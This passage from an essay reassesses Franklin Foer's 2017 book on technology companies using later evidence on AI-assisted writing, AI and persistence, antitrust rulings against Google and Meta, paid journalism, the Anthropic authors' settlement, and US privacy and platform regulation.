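The metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but stayed about as varied as before when people supplied the ideas, although the polished explanations drifted towards a common style. A separate panel of 351 people, who did not know which writers had used AI, generally rated the writers who had received AI ideas as more creative. Each writer therefore had a reason to use a tool that narrowed the range of what everyone produced, which is very close to the combination Thierer found hard to imagine.

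However, the shift is modest, and metaphors are a small part of writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, reviews earlier controlled studies and finds "partial support" for the claim that AI makes writing more uniform. In one of those studies, Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another.

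These results also bear on Foer's 2017 prediction, in the Gizmodo extract, that algorithms would soon begin to replace more creative tasks. He asked why anyone would bother with the tortuous process of writing if a computer could produce something seemingly as good "in a painless flash." His evidence was formulaic news about baseball games and earthquakes, and approximations of art and symphonic music. Since ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, the prediction has looked like one of the least exaggerated passages in the book.

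Dong and Yakura's work suggests one answer to his question. They also had three AI models impersonate every writer in the experiment, and each simulated group was less varied than any of the human groups. The best model's group was about three quarters as diverse as the people working without AI. Stronger models may do better, but for now a society that wants a wide range of ideas has a practical reason to keep people writing.

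### Thinking without help

Foer told Gladstone that if we hand over our decisions, we might find that doing so has "made us stupider than we were." Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested something close to this in randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first trial, 354 American adults attempted fifteen fraction problems. For the first twelve, one group had an AI assistant that would give the correct answer if asked. The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

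The comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and some weak participants in the AI group probably met that threshold by using the AI's answers. In a second trial, with 667 recruits, they tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent. The AI group again skipped more problems, but that difference could have been due to chance. A third trial, on reading comprehension, had broadly similar results, with worse work after the AI was removed.

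In the second trial, 61 percent of the people with an assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

This is better evidence than anything Foer had in 2017, but it supports a milder conclusion than his, that getting answers from a machine can make people work less well on their own immediately afterwards. The sessions lasted only about fifteen minutes, nobody's pay depended on solving the problems, and irritation at losing the assistant might explain some of the skipping. Solving fraction problems is also very different from contemplation. If the harm comes mainly from asking for answers, people could avoid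 much of it by asking for hints, and companies could design assistants that encourage them to.

### What "existential" means

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, observed that people once feared a runaway intelligence that would wipe out humanity, and that an outcry had since grown about AI making them dumber. In 2017 Foer was already calling something like the second fear "existential", and he explained the word differently to different interviewers.

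Foer insisted to Keen that he was speaking literally, in a physical sense. He said that machines would soon be inside people's bodies, along with the companies behind them, and that this would "change what it means to be human." He gave The Verge a milder account, describing the threat as "the destruction of contemplation." In WBUR's *Franklin Foer On The Cyborg Future* (2017), he told the radio host Tom Ashbrook that "the very definition of the human species is at stake." He was calmer on NPR, saying that the merger with machines could turn out beautifully or become a nightmare, and that such high stakes called for extra scepticism.

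The accounts are closer than they sound. Even with Keen, Foer did not mean extinction. When Keen asked him to compare the companies with Donald Trump, he called Trump the more immediate threat to humanity because Zuckerberg cannot engage in nuclear brinkmanship. By "literally", Foer seems to mean that people would survive but stop being human in the sense he cares about. But he applies the word to two very different events, brain implants and distraction. Implants might change the species, but years later most people still carry these machines in their pockets. Distraction has certainly arrived, but a distracted person is still recognisably human.

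To justify calling the threat "existential" rather than serious, Foer also has to show that the damage is permanent. He writes in the Washington Post essay that once people abandon privacy and remake institutions such as publishing, "there's no turning back." Yet when he spoke to Gladstone during the backlash against Facebook, he was excited to see people "taking agency" and hoped they would regain some space in their lives. The book's last page is hopeful too. His evidence supports a claim of serious but reversible harm, which is weaker than the claim in the subtitle.

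In his review for Columbia Magazine, Wu described Foer's report that Larry Page had built Google to create machines that would equal and eventually exceed human intelligence as one of the book's "bizarre treats." This aim may have deserved more concern, since leading laboratories now state similar ones openly. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to ensuring that systems able to outperform humans at most economically valuable work benefit everyone, and said it would try to build them itself. In 2025 Facebook's parent company named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. A critic writing in The Atlantic in 2024 listed among the industry's beliefs that people should welcome the day when machine intelligence surpasses their own.

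Foer had taken Page's ambition seriously as a sign of his character. He told Knowledge at Wharton that people with a messianic mission stop worrying about law, ethics and what they might be destroying. But he called the singularity, the moment when humans merge with machines smarter than themselves, "a bit of sci-fi fantasy" and said he was not really concerned about it.

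## The dispute over monopoly, paid journalism and regulation

Arguments about monopoly, writers' pay and regulation are easier to settle than arguments about free will, because courts, publishers and legislatures have produced a good deal of evidence since 2017. Most reviewers wrote about the book in 2017 and 2018, before the US government had sued Google, Facebook, Amazon or Apple for monopolisation, so both they and Foer were making forecasts.

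### Monopoly

Foer explains in a footnote that he is not using "monopoly" in its technical sense and wants to revive the word as "a core piece of political rhetoric." Horwitz wrote in Commonweal that a footnote like that "should make readers wary of the entire book."

The word "monopoly" does little harm as rhetoric, but Foer also wants antitrust enforcement, and judges use the word in its technical sense. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, a company may dominate a market if it got there by being better. To win a monopolization case, the government has to define the market and show that the company has monopoly power in it and gained or kept that power by something other than competing on the merits.

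Gertner had already observed that the four firms look more like oligopolies than monopolies. Goetz went further and said Foer was wrong to claim that the giants compete only at the margins of their businesses, since Google competes with Apple in phones and with Facebook in advertising. He also listed Bing and DuckDuckGo as alternatives to Google search, Snap as an alternative to Facebook, and Wal-Mart as an alternative to Amazon.

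Other critics expected newcomers to solve the problem. Thierer recalled that people once thought Microsoft, MySpace, AOL Time Warner, BlackBerry and Motorola unassailable. He complained that Foer never considers whether creative destruction, in which newcomers with better products or methods replace dominant firms, might happen again. Howard Schneider made a similar argument in The American Interest. Foer borrows from Wu's *The Master Switch* (2010) the idea of a cycle in which information companies start as somebody's idea and become entrenched giants. Schneider pointed out that Wu's giants then become bureaucratic and unimaginative, so if Google is already entrenched, it should soon be vulnerable.

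Some of these precedents are less reassuring than they seem. Microsoft was still among the world's most valuable companies in 2017. AT&T, which Gertner mentioned as a monopoly whose dominance eventually ended, controlled American telephone service for about seventy years before the government broke it up.

Foer replied that size matters even when prices are low. He told Publishers Weekly that he expected Amazon always to keep its prices low, and to use them as cover for expanding into every market and making producers more dependent on it. He was also less sure that the companies would last than his critics suggest. In the same interview he said that "what looks like immovable power now may actually be quite vulnerable," though he was thinking of a political backlash.

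Thierer quoted Foer on "rejecting the primacy of convenience and low prices" and doubted that regulators would support someone who wanted that. But Foer was describing shoppers who turned to organic food, as Phillips's longer quotation in the Dublin Review of Books shows. Thierer's broader point still holds, because American competition policy had focused on prices for decades and Foer did want to change that.

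The Google search case is the best test of Foer's view. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. He restated his findings a year later in his remedies opinion, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it the default search engine. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to Vaheesan's *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026). These deals kept rivals from collecting the searches they needed to improve. Hardly anyone used the alternatives Goetz pointed to, and Mehta found that Google had "no true competitor."

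This is close to Foer's claim that nobody can match Google without its record of past searches. But Foer thought the advantage of data compounds by itself, while Mehta found that Google had protected it with contracts. If Mehta is right, a court can address it, and he ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He also banned exclusive distribution deals for six years. But he let Google keep its Chrome browser. He also let it go on paying for default placement, because he thought stopping the payments would badly hurt the companies that receive them.

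Vaheesan thought the remedies were far too weak for the offence. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government and which Barry Lynn set up after New America dismissed him. State governments have made a similar complaint on appeal, warning that Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

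Facebook's parent company, however, won its case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge James Boasberg had to decide which companies Meta competes with. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, argued that Facebook and Instagram belonged to a small market of apps for keeping up with friends. Boasberg found that Americans now spend only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. Most of the rest goes to videos from strangers, which people can also get from TikTok and YouTube. When those two apps are included, Meta has about 30 percent of the time people spend, and courts have never treated so small a share as a monopoly. Even without YouTube, Meta's share is only 54 percent.

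This is creative destruction much as Thierer imagined it. TikTok reached the United States in 2018, the year Thierer's review appeared in print, and Boasberg called it Meta's "fiercest rival." But Boasberg ruled only on whether Meta has a monopoly now and left open whether it had one in the past, so the decision doesn't show that Foer was wrong about Facebook in 2017.

It also does not answer Foer's deeper complaint. Schmalhofer, reviewing the book for the Kirk Center, took it to describe a monopoly over people's time, unlike Standard Oil's monopoly over a commodity. Boasberg measured the market by people's time and found several companies competing for it. But Meta responded to TikTok by filling its apps with short videos chosen by an algorithm. People who worry about distraction have little reason to welcome this competition, and breaking up Meta might have increased it.

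When the FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in 2023, they alleged that it keeps prices up across the internet by punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. If they prove this, Foer conceded too much when he called Amazon virtuous about price. The Justice Department sued Apple in 2024, although Foer had told Knowledge at Wharton that Apple troubled him least of the four companies.

| Case | Decision so far | Position in early December 2026 |
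|---|---|---|
| Google, search | Illegal monopoly (2024); no breakup (2025) | Both sides are appealing |
| Google, advertising technology | Illegal monopoly (2025); no breakup (2026) | Google is appealing |
| Meta | No current monopoly (2025) | The FTC is appealing |
| Amazon | None | Awaiting trial |
| Apple | None | Awaiting trial |

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the government has failed in all three of its attempts to break up large technology companies. Foer and his critics can each find some support in the rulings. Judges have twice found Google to be a monopolist in the technical sense, which Foer said he did not mean, but none has ordered a breakup like the one that ended AT&T's monopoly.

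### Whether AI companies are the newcomers

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, look like the challengers that Thierer and Schneider predicted. Mehta wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case." No witness at the first trial had described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead.

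Foer did not foresee the rise of an independent company like OpenAI. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the greatest ambition in Silicon Valley was no longer to displace Google or Facebook but "to get bought by Google and Facebook." Neither company has bought OpenAI, which was worth $300 billion by the time of the remedies hearing.

But Mehta also found that no rival had yet taken search business from Google, and that the AI summaries Google places above its results had increased the number of searches in the United States by 1.5 to 2 percent. Google and Amazon have also invested in one of the new AI companies, Anthropic, and Microsoft, one of Thierer's examples of a fallen giant, had put more than $13 billion into another, OpenAI, by the time of the first trial. When OpenAI asked to use Google's search results to keep its answers accurate and up to date, Google refused.

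The new market was also concentrated early. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85 percent of American chatbot use in December 2024, against 7 percent for Google's Gemini and 3 percent for Claude. Those figures are old for a fast-moving market, and two witnesses from Google, which had an interest in saying so, called the competition the fiercest they had seen. Mehta extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini because he worried that Google might carry its dominance into AI.

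Challengers did appear, as the critics predicted, but Foer was right to doubt that they would spread power widely. A handful of companies still decide what most people see when they look something up, and OpenAI is now one of them. Chatbots may make his point about gatekeepers more pressing, because a search engine offers a page of links to choose from, while a chatbot usually gives one answer.

### Paid writing

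As evidence about writers' pay, Foer notes that websites still offered the $150 The New Republic had paid for a review in the 1930s. Based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, $150 in 1935 had the buying power of about $3,500 in 2025. The equivalent ranges from roughly $2,900 for a fee paid in 1930 to $3,700 for one paid in 1933, when prices were at their lowest.

Foer's comparison is startling but not quite fair, because it sets one well-regarded print magazine against websites in general, and far fewer people could publish a review in the 1930s. It is better evidence that websites pay badly for reviews than that writers as a whole have lost 95% of their income.

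In a passage that Schneider quotes, Foer says advertising money moved from the press to Facebook and Google because they "simply do a much better job" of holding people's attention. The second Google case suggests he was too generous to Google. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in the technology that places advertisements on websites. Publishers who wanted to sell space through Google's advertising exchange, which they could hardly do without, also had to use its software to manage that space. Brinkema called this "coercive," and Vaheesan argues that it left less money for journalism. In September 2026 she declined to make Google sell either product but ordered it to open up its technology. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Gannett and the Daily Mail are among the publishers now pressing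 their own claims against Google.

Foer argued that publications should stop chasing advertisers and charge their readers instead. In The Millions, LaBrie compared this to fighting climate change by going back to horse-drawn carriages. She thought subscriptions worked for The New York Times and The New Yorker partly because their readers were old enough to remember paying for information. She predicted that media organisations with paywalls "will wither and die."

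The most prominent paid publications have thrived. The Times had about 3.6 million subscriptions at the end of 2017 and more than 12 million subscribers by late 2025. The Atlantic, Foer's own magazine, introduced a paywall in 2019, passed a million subscribers in 2024 and returned to profit. Goetz had recommended BuzzFeed's founder as a better guide to the future than Foer, but BuzzFeed closed its free news site in 2023.

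Foer clearly won this argument, though less decisively than one might conclude from the numbers. Many of the Times's customers pay for games, recipes or sports coverage, not the contemplative reading he had in mind. Both publications were also famous before they asked anyone to pay, and their success does little to help a small magazine or a freelance reviewer.

LaBrie also predicted that information would get around paywalls, and she may yet be right, because a chatbot can summarise reporting for someone who never visits the publication that paid for it. The government asked Mehta to give publishers more choice about how Google uses their work, but he refused because he saw no connection between that request and Google's illegal conduct.

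Foer accused technology billionaires of eroding the institutions that inform democracy. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews also objected that The Washington Post, which Bezos had bought in 2013, was then leading the press in resisting the Trump administration. Foer answered in Publishers Weekly that the paper had become much better and gave most of the credit to its editor, Marty Baron. He added that oligarchs often try to launder their reputations.

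The example looks much weaker now. Baron retired in 2021. In October 2024 Bezos stopped the Post from endorsing a presidential candidate after its editorial writers had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris, and more than 250,000 subscribers cancelled. Bezos argued that endorsements make newspapers look biased, which is a respectable view, but he acted on it less than two weeks before the election. In February 2025 he told the opinion staff to defend personal liberties and free markets and to leave opposing views to others. In February 2026 the Post laid off about a third of its staff and closed its books section. Bezos did pay for several good years at the paper, but they depended on his continuing to want them, a weakness Foer knew from working for Hughes.

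AI companies have since started a new dispute over what writing is worth. Foer had accused Silicon Valley of contempt for copyright, and a 2025 court ruling partly supported him. Federal judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but could not download pirated copies to build a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' lawsuit, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. Lawyers' fees come out of that, and many authors have to split the rest with a publisher. Even before those deductions, $3,000 is less than The New Republic paid for a book review in 1935, adjusted for inflation.

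The settlement compensates authors for piracy but does not give them a continuing share of income from the models. Alsup's ruling implies that a company could have avoided paying by buying a copy of each book.

Some publishers have chosen to sell access instead. In May 2024 The Atlantic agreed to license its articles to OpenAI, which can show them in ChatGPT's answers with links back to the magazine. Foer had warned that publications absorb the values of the platforms they depend on. A magazine with a million subscribers can leave such a deal more easily than The New Republic could have given up Facebook in 2014, but OpenAI may still become the kind of gatekeeper Foer described. Individual freelance writers have almost no power to negotiate a deal like this.

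### Regulation

Foer's proposed Data Protection Authority would protect privacy the way the government protects the environment. In the passage Schneider quotes, Foer says he doesn't want to stop companies from collecting or exploiting data altogether, but citizens should have a right to "purge data" held on companies' servers. LaBrie likened the agency to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices banks and lenders. European countries have had data protection authorities for decades, so the idea was new only to the United States.

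Schneider thought American courts would probably strike the agency down under the First Amendment. He also suspected that any bureaucracy that could censor would eventually do so. His legal prediction has some support in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of records of what doctors prescribe, because the law singled out marketers. But the United States has long regulated credit reports and medical records, and limiting how long a shop may keep someone's address is far from censorship.

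California has since tested the idea. Its legislature passed a general privacy law in 2018 that lets residents see and delete much of the data companies hold about them. In 2020 its voters created an agency to enforce the law, the nearest American equivalent to the authority Foer proposed. Since January 2026 Californians have also been able to send a single request for every registered data broker to delete their records. About twenty states now have general privacy laws, most of them weaker. Congress considered national bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither.

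Schneider's prediction has therefore not come true in California, but the country still has no national regulator of the kind Foer hoped for. Relying on one would also be risky, because in 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismantle most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, LaBrie's model for such a regulator.

Foer's other idea was to treat companies such as Google and Facebook as public trustees, which is how the United States has regulated broadcasters since the Radio Act of 1927. A station that gets a licence to use the airwaves must serve the public interest, and it can lose the licence if it does not. Foer also hinted that platforms should have to give equal access to many sources and points of view.

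Thierer called this "an odd model for an anti-monopolist." He argued that ninety years of broadcast licensing had led to regulators who served the industry, few choices for audiences, little innovation, and both obvious and subtle censorship. He was particularly critical of the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects and present contrasting views. He said stations avoided controversial subjects to stay out of trouble.

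The Supreme Court upheld the Fairness Doctrine in 1969, partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce, and the Federal Communications Commission abandoned it in 1987. Scarcity is a poor argument for applying such a rule to the internet, where anyone can start a website. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws restricting how platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a company exercises free speech when it selects and arranges what appears in a feed like Facebook's, and that a state may not interfere just to create a better balance of opinion. This reasoning makes Foer's equal-access rule very hard to defend in court.

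Later events also support Thierer's warning about subtle censorship. In September 2025 the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened action against stations that carried Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show over a monologue he disliked, and ABC suspended the show for several days. A government with similar licensing power over Google and Facebook could put pressure on far more speech.

Privacy rules avoid most of this danger because they limit what companies know about people without restricting what the companies publish. Horwitz, a First Amendment scholar, said he did not object to Foer's proposals, though he found them unoriginal.

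Since Foer wrote, Congress has ordered one major social media company, TikTok, to change hands. A 2024 law required its Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Legislators cited national security concerns. TikTok's success later helped Meta defeat the FTC's antitrust case.
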